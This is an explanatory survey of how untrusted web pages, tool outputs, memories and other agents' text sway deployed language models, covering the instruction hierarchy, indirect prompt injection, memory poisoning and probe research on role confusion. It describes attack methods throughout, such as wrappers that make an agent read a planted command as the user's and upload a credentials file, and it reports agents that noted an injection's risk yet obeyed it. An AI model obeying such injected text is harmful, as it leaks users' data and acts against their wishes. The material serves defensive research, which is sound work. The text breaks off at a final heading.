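# How untrusted third-party content influences a deployed model's beliefs and actions

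## What is untrusted third-party content, and how does it reach a deployed model?

A deployed language model is a model used in a product, such as a chat assistant, a search service or a program that sorts email. Before the model produces any output, the product's software assembles a single sequence of text for it to read, called the context window. The company that built the product wrote some of that text, and the user typed some more. The rest can come from almost anyone, and includes web pages, emails, files, the results of other programs, notes from earlier sessions and messages from other models. Untrusted content is text in the context window whose author has no authority over the model. The author's motives don't matter, so an honest customer review counts as untrusted content just as a forged one does.

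Such text matters more when the model is an agent, which can act as well as answer because it can call tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command shell. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of attacks on the live web, lists the effects a hostile page can have on an agent besides biasing its answer: suppressed or false information, unintended actions, and exposure of private material from the context.

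### The context window and the order of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a model's input as a list of messages. Each message has a role tag that marks its source: "system" for OpenAI, "developer" for the company that built the application, "user" for the person at the keyboard, "assistant" for the model's earlier output, and "tool" for the output of a program.

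Tool calls run in a loop. A system or developer message lists the available tools and explains each one. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, the software runs the tool and appends the result under the tool tag, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, expresses the context at step $t$ as

$$C_t = (C_{\text{sys-dev}},\; C_{\text{user}},\; C_{\text{agent},t},\; C_{\text{env},t})$$

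The four parts hold the system and developer text, the user's text, the agent's own record, and whatever the environment returned. Untrusted sources feed the last part, $C_{\text{env},t}$, which grows whenever the agent opens a page. A function $\Gamma$ joins all four into one model input, $x_t = \Gamma(C_t)$, so third-party text ends up in the same sequence as the developer's.

The instruction hierarchy is the order of authority that developers want a model to give these roles. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules first, followed by system, developer and user messages. Tool output, quoted text, images and attached files have no authority unless a higher-ranked party delegates it, and the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. Anthropic has a similar rule for its Claude models. It calls the parties whose instructions count "principals" (Anthropic itself, the businesses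 that deploy Claude, and users) and classes tool results, search results and shared documents as "conversational inputs". If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note that they are there and then act on what its principals want.

Both companies are describing how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, because training lags behind revisions, cannot cover every situation and sometimes generalises in unintended ways. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further revision of the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. They mention changes on teenage users and false premises, among others, but none to the order of authority. Role tags are also made of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and models follow them imperfectly.

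### A purchasing agent and its entry points

Suppose a user asks an agent for a good office lamp. The agent searches a marketplace, reads the sellers' pages and the reviews, and buys one. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) places such an agent in a mock shop that displays eight listings taken from Amazon, in two rows of four. The model receives a screenshot and a request to choose for a typical person, explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives the sellers agents as well, so the buyer's agent can search, exchange messages, receive order proposals and pay.

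Different people can write at each point where text enters the agent's context.

| Entry point | What the purchasing agent reads there | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The request, and anything the user pasted in | The user, and the author of the pasted text |
| Retrieval | Documents that a search step fetched to help answer a question | Anyone whose document the search step can find |
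| Web pages | Listings, reviews, advertisements | Sellers, reviewers, advertisers, the marketplace |
| Tool descriptions | Short texts on what each tool does | The tool's vendor |
| Tool outputs | Delivery quotes, price feeds, emails | The tool's operator, and anyone whose text the tool passes on |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The agent, after reading any of the above; in some systems, other users |
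| Other agents | Offers from sellers' agents, reports from helper agents | The other agent, and whoever wrote what it read |

The user's message is on the list because it can contain text the user didn't write. A role tag records only the channel through which text arrived. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with a request to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them. The request arrives under the user tag, although the user did not write it and may never have read it. OpenAI wants the model to infer where the pasted text begins and ends, treat it as quoted, and ask the user before taking any action with serious consequences.

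An agent reads tool descriptions before it calls any tool, and in OpenAI's format they sit in a system or developer message, where text has high authority. A description written by an outside vendor therefore puts third-party text in a high-authority position. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a paper on injection in agents that act on their own initiative, points out that an attacker can therefore influence which tool the agent selects as well as what it reads afterwards. *Toolflation* (2026) studies that choice in an experimental market where sellers' agents rewrite their tools' descriptions over repeated rounds and buyers' agents pick a tool from the descriptions alone. The experimenters had run every tool on every task beforehand, so they knew whether the chosen tool would have answered the question.

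Memory lets text outlast the session in which it arrived, and when users share a memory, one user's message becomes third-party content for the next. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) distinguishes attackers who edit the stored records from those who manipulate the agent into storing the text itself. Researchers used the second method against ElizaOS, an agent that handles cryptocurrency, and the planted text reached other users' sessions through the shared conversation history. MINJA, a 2025 attack, requires no access to the storage. The attacker queries the agent as an ordinary user would, and the agent saves the malicious record. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports that MINJA's insertions succeed 98.2% of the time.

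Text from another agent may have more than one author, since that agent may be repeating something it read. Under Anthropic's rule, even when a Claude model delegates work to subagents within one system, it should treat their reports as conversational inputs rather than as instructions it must follow.

### Orders, evidence and optimised wording

To try to get an AI agent to buy its lamp, a seller can use an order, evidence, or wording chosen for its measured effect on models. An order, such as "buy this lamp", works only if the model treats the seller as someone entitled to give instructions. Evidence is a claim about what is true, such as "this lamp lasts longest". It can work without that authority if the model finds it credible, and it may well be correct. Optimised wording is found by trying many variants on a model and keeping whichever shifts the output most. The resulting text may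 look like ordinary sales copy or like gibberish, and what it asserts may not explain why it works.

Allouah and colleagues tested a mild form of optimisation by giving a seller's agent data on competitors' sales and asking it to improve one product's description. A single round of edits produced a significant gain in market share in 25% of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. In *Toolflation*, the claims in sellers' agents' descriptions grew even though nobody asked for this and the agents' prompt mentioned neither rivals nor honesty.

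In practice, evidence and instructions can be hard to separate. Suppose a lamp seller's page states that the buyer's employer permits purchases only from this seller. The sentence reports a rule rather than giving a command, but it can have the same effect, because the agent ought to follow that rule if it existed. A model could treat every instruction on the page as mere information, as the instruction hierarchy requires, and still buy the lamp because it believed the false report. The better reason to doubt the sentence is that a lamp seller is a poor source on another company's purchasing policy.

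One of OpenAI's examples has the same structure. A model must label blog comments as spam or not spam, and one comment includes a note to language models that the comment is relevant and not spam. The note is phrased as a claim, but its purpose is to make the model label the comment as not spam.

Users can also delegate some authority to third-party content by telling an agent to follow it. A user may tell an agent to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, unaware that an intruder has added a step that switches off two-factor authentication. Much legitimate work depends on this kind of delegation. A coding assistant, for instance, is supposed to follow the instructions in a project's README file. OpenAI advises ignoring instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, following those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and asking when an instruction might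 be intended but could do serious damage.

### What "belief" means

A model's belief can be defined operationally as the answer it gives, or the probability it assigns, when someone asks it whether a claim is true. This definition doesn't require a view on whether models have convictions. A researcher can ask the model which lamp lasts longest, with and without the seller's page in its context, and compare the answers. The researcher can measure the effect on action separately by checking which lamp the agent buys. An instruction on the page might change the purchase but not the answer about durability, whereas persuasive evidence would normally change both.

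Allouah and colleagues measured influence through purchases alone. They shuffled positions, labels, prices, ratings and review counts across 500 scenarios for each product category and fitted a conditional logit model to the results. In that model the probability that the agent picks product $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

where $U_j$ is a weighted sum of the product's features. A place in the top row added 1.224 to $U_j$ for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.045 for GPT-4.1 and 0.344 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since $e^{1.224}$ is about 3.4, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a product in the top row 3.4 times as often as an identical one directly below it; the ratios for the other two are about 2.8 and 1.4. Those weights summarise how often the models chose what, and they hold whether or not anything inside the model resembles a preference for the top row. They also belong to particular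 versions of models from 2025. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection means putting instructions into a model's input to override what the legitimate parties want. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer tells a car dealer's sales bot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instructions in content that the model will read on someone else's behalf. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a page for the general public, uses "prompt injection" only for the indirect case, in which a third party misleads the model, and compares it to phishing.

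*AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, gives three reasons why the indirect kind can do more harm. An innocent user triggers it just by asking the agent to fetch something, the agent often has powerful tools, and an attacker can reach many agents by planting it on many pages, without dealing with the agents' owners.

Indirect prompt injection covers only instructions. A false claim about a lamp's lifetime reaches the context window by the same path but contains no instruction, so a filter that removes every injected instruction could leave the claim in place.

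Untrusted text can also reach a model through its training data. Chu classifies attacks by when they take effect: within one call to the model, within a session, across sessions through memory, or from a payload in the training data or the model's weights. A poisoned memory may last for months, but an operator can undo its effect by deleting the note, because the model itself hasn't changed. Planted training data alters the model before deployment and leaves no text in the context for the model to evaluate.

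### Why a useful model must heed some strangers

An agent that ignored all untrusted content could not shop for its user. In Bansal and colleagues' market, the buyer's agent finds out which businesses can meet a request, and at what price, by asking them. Often the only source of information is a party with an interest in the agent's decision. Allouah and colleagues also found that relevant content can influence agents too little. When agents chose among listings that were identical except that one had an average rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated one in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%.

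The aim, then, is for each piece of text to have the weight it deserves, and probability theory gives that a definite meaning. A claim should shift the odds in favour of a conclusion by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{text appears} \mid \text{conclusion true})}{P(\text{text appears} \mid \text{conclusion false})}$$

Suppose eight lamps are for sale and each is equally likely to be the most durable, so the odds for any one of them are 1 to 7. If every seller would write "lasts longest" whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the phrase should not change the odds. Now suppose a testing laboratory puts its mark on 80% of the lamps that are the most durable in their group and on 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio for a marked lamp is 16, so its odds become 16 to 7 and its probability of being the most durable rises from 12.5% to about 70%.

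Both developers ask their models to judge how trustworthy a source is. Anthropic says that Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool and should be sceptical of low-quality websites. OpenAI considers an instruction file in the current project likely to be more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder. But the signs of a good source usually reach the model as text too. If a seller's page shows a laboratory's mark, the agent has only the seller's claim that the laboratory approved the lamp until it looks the lamp up on the laboratory's own site.

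## Why do models obey instructions in text they were only meant to read?

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted some experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. He asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore that request and write something else. GPT-3 followed the instruction, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and explained that the trick was a security problem because developers were already building products by joining a fixed prompt to whatever a user typed. Three days later, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people soon made it write things its owners had not intended.

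These were direct injections. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) with demonstrating the indirect form.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison compared the problem to SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting the name from a form into a query. An attacker can type a "name" containing a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and follow it with a command to delete a table. The database processes the combined string as SQL and runs the command.

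Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for a value, such as a name, and sends the value separately. The database treats it only as a value to look up, whatever characters it contains. Willison hoped language models could similarly have one input for instructions and another for data. But one GPT-3 model already had separate fields for instructions and data, and text in the data field could still take control of the model. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, admitted that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the language model designs of the time.

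David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two can mislead engineers. Executing instructions and storing data are different operations in a database engine, so an engineer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model has a single operation, predicting the next token from all the text so far. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model predicts its answer from text that includes both the recruiter's request and the candidate's line, and nothing in that process prevents the line from working as an instruction.

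David C suggests calling a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that anyone can fully repair a language model, and he advises designers to limit the harm a tricked model can do.

This argument explains why no one can offer a guarantee for models like the one parameterised queries give for databases. It doesn't establish how often a model will obey text it was only meant to read. A system that only predicts the next token can still learn that text after a tool tag should rarely be obeyed, and developers train their models to learn this. The product's software inserts the tags, and outsiders normally can't, so a model that judged authority by tags alone would be hard to fool, but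 whether models do this is an empirical question.

### What behaviour can reveal

One way to test the instruction hierarchy is to swap instructions between the system and user roles and see whether the output changes. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites Geng and colleagues (2025) among those who found that such swaps often make no difference, and Zverev and colleagues (2025) for evidence that models separate instructions from data poorly.

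Two faults could explain these findings. A model might fail to register where a piece of text came from, or it might register the source correctly but give it too little weight. Both faults can produce the same output, so behavioural tests alone can't distinguish them.

When a model resists an injected command, the reason can be unclear too. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden command to send a file of passwords to a stranger, and refuses. Ye and colleagues offer two possible explanations. In "role perception", the model represents the command as tool output and ignores it, however the attacker phrases it. In "attack memorization", the model recognises a request for a password file as a familiar attack from its training. Memorisation gives weaker protection, because an attacker only has to find an unfamiliar request. The model may also refuse a user who has a good reason to upload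 the file, because it is reacting to the request itself rather than its source.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models depend on memorisation, partly because human attackers who adapt to a model often defeat it even when its benchmark scores are nearly perfect. But their two explanations don't cover every possibility. An agent asked to summarise a page could decline to upload passwords because uploading them does nothing to summarise the page. It wouldn't need to correctly identify who wrote the command or remember similar attacks. This is close to OpenAI's advice that models ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task.

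### How a role probe works

To find out what a model registers about the source of text, researchers can look at its internal computations. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers for every token, known as the token's hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states. Ye and colleagues built probes for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the private reasoning that some models write before they answer. Given the hidden state $h_t$ of token $t$, the probe assigns each role $r$ a probability:

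$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'}}}$$

Training sets the weights $w_r$ and $b_r$. The probe is linear, so it scores each role by a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role a token's "Userness", and use "Toolness", "Assistantness" and "Systemness" in the same way.

The training examples determine what the probe measures. In real conversations, text under the user tag also sounds like a user, with plenty of questions and requests. A probe trained on real conversations could score well by detecting tone, in which case its scores wouldn't measure the effect of the tags. The researchers instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and made five copies of every passage, one inside each role's tags. The copies have the same wording, so the probe has to tell them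 apart by how the tags change the hidden states of the words inside them. The researchers also excluded the tags' own tokens from training and used random filler text so that a passage's position wouldn't give away its role.

A high Userness score means a token's hidden state resembles that of neutral text inside user tags. If a model represented the source of text using only its tags, a request inside tool tags would score low on Userness no matter how much it sounded like a user's.

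### What the probes found

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. With the correct tags in place, the user's words averaged 74% Userness and the assistant's words 96% Assistantness. Although the probes had learned only from tags, these scores were still 75% and 92% after the researchers deleted all the tags. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the assistant's words still averaged 92% Assistantness and only 1% Userness.

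A probe trained to detect tags also responded to style. This suggests that the model represents "has a user tag" and "sounds like a user" in much the same way, and that style has more effect when the two conflict.

The researchers repeated the test on four open-weight models with 200 conversations from public collections. This time they moved the conversations into tool tags, to imitate an agent reading a web page that contains text written like a user's request. The table shows the average scores for the users' words.

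| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Moving the text into tool tags lowered its Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, but on every model, the probe still classified it as user text far more often than as tool text. The gap was smaller for commands hidden in web pages, which averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness across 100 attacks. Ye and colleagues found a similar confusion when untrusted text imitated a model's own reasoning. Rewording the imitation in another style removed most of its effect.

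For the system role, position in the context had the effect that style had for other roles. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the context scored close to 100% Systemness, and the score fell as the text went on. A genuine system prompt with the correct tags scored only about 5% when placed 100 tokens in. The model may rely mostly on position to identify system text, which could explain why swapping the system and user tags had little effect on behaviour.

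The researchers tested this idea on 160 prompts from Geng and colleagues, each with conflicting system and user instructions. Before the model answered, they measured the ratio of Systemness to Userness and used it to predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ratio scored 0.74, and prompt length scored 0.59. Role confusion predicted the outcome better than length did, but it left many failures unexplained.

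### From confusion to obedience

Ye and colleagues connected these scores to actual attacks by testing an agent running on gpt-oss-20b. They asked it to summarise a Wikipedia article into which they had inserted a command to find a file of credentials and upload it to an outside server. They kept the command's wording the same and wrote 212 wrappers to put around it. Of these, 73 stated in plain words who was speaking, 42 used the role markers of other models, 67 varied the formatting of such markers, and 30 gave no sign of a role.

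The Userness score covered only the command, not the wrapper or the rest of the page, so any difference in the score reflected how the wrapper changed the model's representation of identical words. Wrappers that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Simply stating that the user was speaking could therefore make the model represent the command like text under a user tag. This may be partly because, before developers introduced formal tags, people marked speakers by typing "User:" and "Assistant:" into the prompt, and models learned to continue the text accordingly.

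In 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when Userness was in the lowest band and 70% of the time when it was in the highest, with a nearly steady rise in between. The researchers could compute the score before the agent wrote anything, so they could use it to predict how likely the agent was to upload the file.

Wrappers that mention the user might simply be better attacks for some other reason. To check, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for the probability $p$ that an attack succeeds:

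$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $U$ is the command's average Userness on a scale from 0 to 1, and each $D$ equals 1 if the wrapper declares that role and 0 otherwise. Wrappers that declare the assistant role are the baseline. Userness predicts success even among wrappers that declare the same role, where an extra 0.1 of Userness multiplies the odds of success by $e^{0.601}$, or about 1.8.

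In the regression, at equal Userness, the odds of success are still about 2.3 times as high for a wrapper that declares the user role as for one that declares the assistant role. So some of the wrapper's effect must come from something the score doesn't capture, or the score must measure the model's representation imprecisely.

### Does the confusion cause the obedience?

Ye and colleagues present role confusion as the cause of prompt injection. They changed the wrapper around a fixed command and the success rate changed, which shows that wording affects obedience. This doesn't by itself show that the wording works by changing who the model represents as speaking. A wrapper that announces a message from the user could also make the command stand out from the article around it, and the model might obey for that reason. Userness, the degree to which the model represents the text as the user's,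 might rise at the same time without contributing to the result.

In their experiments on agents and on imitated reasoning, Ye and colleagues altered the text. A more direct experiment would keep the text the same, shift the command's hidden states towards or away from what the probe classifies as user text, and test whether the agent became more or less obedient.

Linear probes also limit what the scores can prove. When text under a tool tag scores 80% Userness, its style has pushed the hidden state in the same direction as a user tag would. Information about the tool tag could still survive in parts of the hidden state that the probe doesn't measure, and the fall of 3 to 12 points shows that the tag has at least some effect. The paper's evidence therefore doesn't fully support its claim that, to the model, sounding like a role is "indistinguishable" from being that role.

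The tests of style covered four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, but all 1,000 attacks on an agent used gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to hijack. In another of the paper's experiments, ordinary injections succeeded against it in 26% of attempts and against the other models in at most 2%. Userness may predict attack success less well in models that already resist most attacks.

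### The knowledge–action gap

A rival explanation is that models often detect that something is wrong but fail to act on it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, call this a knowledge–action gap. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some tool results contain injected instructions. They labelled each turn by whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of whether the model obeyed it. They then trained linear probes to predict this label from the model's hidden state just before it began its reply.

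Across eight open models of between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes had an AUC between 0.934 and 0.979 on tasks, attacks and system prompts not used in training. Yet the models differed widely in how often they obeyed injected instructions. Attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 0.4% of the time against the much larger GLM-5.2, although the probe was slightly more accurate on Qwen3-8B. Vulnerable models therefore had information about the injection too. In 47% of 634 turns where the probe had correctly flagged an injection, Qwen3-8B explicitly noted the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action.

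Dong and colleagues also inserted a short reminder about injections at the start of the model's reasoning on every turn. On a difficult set of attacks, this cut the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 3.6%. The model apparently had enough information to resist once reminded to use it. But it also completed fewer ordinary tasks, down from 65.6% to 54.3%, so part of the improvement may have come from greater suspicion of everything.

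These results don't directly contradict the role-confusion account, because the two kinds of probe measure different things. A model can detect an injection without representing who wrote it. It might only be responding to wording typical of attacks, which Ye and colleagues would count as memorisation. To interpret their probe's signal, Dong and colleagues had each model choose between paired statements about its situation and compared the choices with the probe's scores. On Qwen3-8B, the closest match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, which connects the instruction with its source. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model retained no information about the source.

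Both accounts could hold for the same attack, since the probes are also applied at different positions. Role probes are applied to the tokens of the command, while Dong and colleagues probe the hidden state at the end of the context. The model might represent the command as user text at those tokens, yet its hidden state might still contain a sign of the attack when it starts to reply.

Wen and colleagues ran the kind of intervention that these studies of probes lack, though they studied obedience rather than role. They set up models as customer-service agents for a fictional company and sent them 300 queries, some of them attacks. When a model obeyed an attack, they reran it and replaced the hidden state of the prompt's last token, at a single layer, with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. On Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the replacement had little effect up to layer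 18. At layer 24 it turned about nine in ten obedient runs into refusals, while random changes of the same size had much less effect. Yet a probe at the first layer already distinguished attacks from harmless queries with at least 80% accuracy.

So the model held information about the attack long before the point where changing its hidden state could alter its response. That fits a gap between knowledge and action, but the information at the first layer was shallow and seems to have consisted largely of familiar spellings. When the researchers disguised attacks by replacing letters with digits, a detector at layer 1 caught only 13.3% of them, while one at layer 24 caught them all.

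The experiment also doesn't closely resemble an agent reading a web page. Most of the attacks were direct ones that the researchers wrote for the study. On two public collections of more varied attacks, the replacement reversed only about 12% of the runs in which the model had obeyed. On a set of 600 indirect injections, it did no better than a random change. It did reverse 95.5% in a smaller set when the researchers used the average from direct attacks instead. The effect was weaker in reasoning models and in agents, where no single token seemed to control the outcome.

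In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared several kinds of internal signal on two more open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They adapted role probes to measure the Systemness of untrusted text, instead of the Userness measured in the earlier experiment. They then tested how well each signal separated attacks from harmless text, scoring successful and failed attacks separately. The table gives the AUC for three of the signals.

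| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemness (adapted role probe) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| PIShield (trained to detect injections) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Dong and colleagues' exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

Systemness separated successful attacks better than failed ones, as the role-confusion account predicts. PIShield separated failed attacks better, perhaps because an obvious attack is easy both for a detector to catch and for the model to reject.

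Some of the link between Systemness and success may come from how the researchers assembled their attacks. To get more successes, they replaced some failed attacks with versions that presented the instruction as authoritative. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The difference in Systemness was larger on Qwen, however, so the rewritten attacks can't account for all of the link.

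The exposure probe was trained only to tell whether an injection was present, but it also detected successful attacks better than failed ones. In these two models, an internal sign of an injection could therefore be clear even when the model obeyed the injection. This makes it harder to draw a simple line between recognising an attack and giving it authority.

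## How does a document with no instruction in it change a model's answer?

A web page can change a model's answer without containing an instruction. If a model reads on a page that a lamp lasts 20,000 hours, it will probably repeat the figure. The instruction hierarchy doesn't forbid this, since tool output is meant to be used as information. The risk is that the model gives the page too much or too little weight compared with other pages and with what it learned in training.

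Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from training alone, and is named for the parameters that store it. A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between that knowledge and a document in the context, or between two such documents. A document can create a conflict even if its author isn't trying to persuade the model. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) also studies how answers change when a model accumulates text through ordinary reading or research.

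### How researchers test a knowledge conflict

The experimenter first asks a question "closed-book", with no document in the context, and records the answer. The experimenter then adds a document that supports a different answer, asks again, and counts how often the model switches. A common measure is the memorisation ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

where $f_m$ is how often the model repeats its closed-book answer and $f_c$ is how often it gives the document's answer. The ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither. In one early test a model gave its original answer 17% of the time and the document's answer 47% of the time. That makes the ratio 27%, although more than a third of the answers were something else.

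A closed-book answer may be little more than a guess, so some researchers check it first. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked each model to write a passage supporting its answer, then showed it that passage and dropped the question if the answer changed. GPT-4 changed its answer on 3.9% of the questions in PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works.

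### Why the early results disagreed

Early studies reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether models keep answering from their training when a text contradicts it. Most of the disagreement arises because the tests differed in whether that text was coherent, whether it appeared alone, and how strongly the model favored its first answer.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) made contrary documents for *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by replacing each mention of the right answer in a passage with another entity of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. They concluded that models rely too much on parametric knowledge. The 17% and 47% above come from this work.

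Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test with a model that could read up to 100 passages at once, and swapped the answer in all of them. The memorisation ratio fell to 3.6%. A model apparently learns to copy from documents if copying usually worked in training. One model was trained on sets of 100 passages, which contained the right answer 89% of the time. Its ratio was only 1.5% even when it read a single passage, so the number of passages in the test wasn't the main reason for the low ratio. Another model was trained on one passage per question, which contained the right answer less than half the time, and its ratio was 14.1%. These were small models built for answering questions, though, and general chat models learn from much more varied material.

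Xie and colleagues suspected that swapping names made documents too incoherent to change a model's answer. In one example, they replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the American capital that also mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." So they had ChatGPT write coherent passages supporting the wrong answer, and models switched to that answer far more often. The table shows the memorisation ratio on PopQA as the balance of evidence changed.

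| Passages supporting the model's own answer | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 1 of 3 | 50.3% | 30.0% | 21.6% |
| 1 of 2 | 65.4% | 43.0% | 58.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 91.0% | 86.2% | 72.9% |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 almost always gave up its answer when it saw only contrary passages, but kept it about two times in three when it saw one passage on each side. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which may be too harsh. Two equally reliable documents that disagree cancel out, so a reader who keeps their earlier view has made no mistake. The model had also written the supporting passage itself, which may have made that passage more persuasive for reasons unrelated to its content.

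The experiments above tried to change answers that were mostly right. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) instead collected questions that models got wrong and supplied real documents containing the right answer. For instance, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, while the document said cholera. Across six collections of questions, three open models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B switched to the right answer about 77% of the time. In most of the remaining cases they changed to a different wrong answer, so misreading the document was a bigger problem than keeping the original answer. Models were more likely to keep a wrong answer when it also appeared somewhere in the document.

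A model is more likely to keep its remembered answer when the fact is well known. When GPT-4 was given one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, its memorisation ratio, the share of times it chose the remembered answer over the contradicting one, reached 80% for entities with the most-visited Wikipedia pages. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, also found that models relied on documents for obscure facts and more on memory for common ones.

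A model can hold more firmly to its wrong answers than to its right ones. When Jin and colleagues gave ChatGPT three contrary documents, its memorisation ratio was 51% if its first answer had been wrong and 18% if it had been right. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. But on the same questions, six of the seven open models they tested kept wrong answers no more often than right ones, so the pattern may be specific to ChatGPT.

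### Does a changed answer mean a changed belief?

Somewhat newer models show the same readiness to switch. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in ten languages. When a model had answered a PopQA question correctly and then read one contrary document, it kept the right answer only 13.4% of the time. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning, the figure was 28.4%. The researchers turned off extended reasoning in models that had it, and a model that reasons before answering might notice more of the contradictions.

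A model may also switch its answer because it is following instructions. Xie and colleagues told models in the prompt to answer from the evidence supplied. A model that did so reported what the document claimed, which isn't necessarily what it would say if someone asked whether the claim was true.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked models directly whether claims were true, including some that contradicted well-known facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% of these falsehoods with no supporting report and 16% after reading three identical news reports. For phi4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, the figures were 7% and 24%. The models and facts differ from those in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so the lower numbers can't be attributed entirely to the wording of the question. Still, a test that tells a model to use a document probably overstates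 how far the document would change its judgement in general.

### Which features of a source matter?

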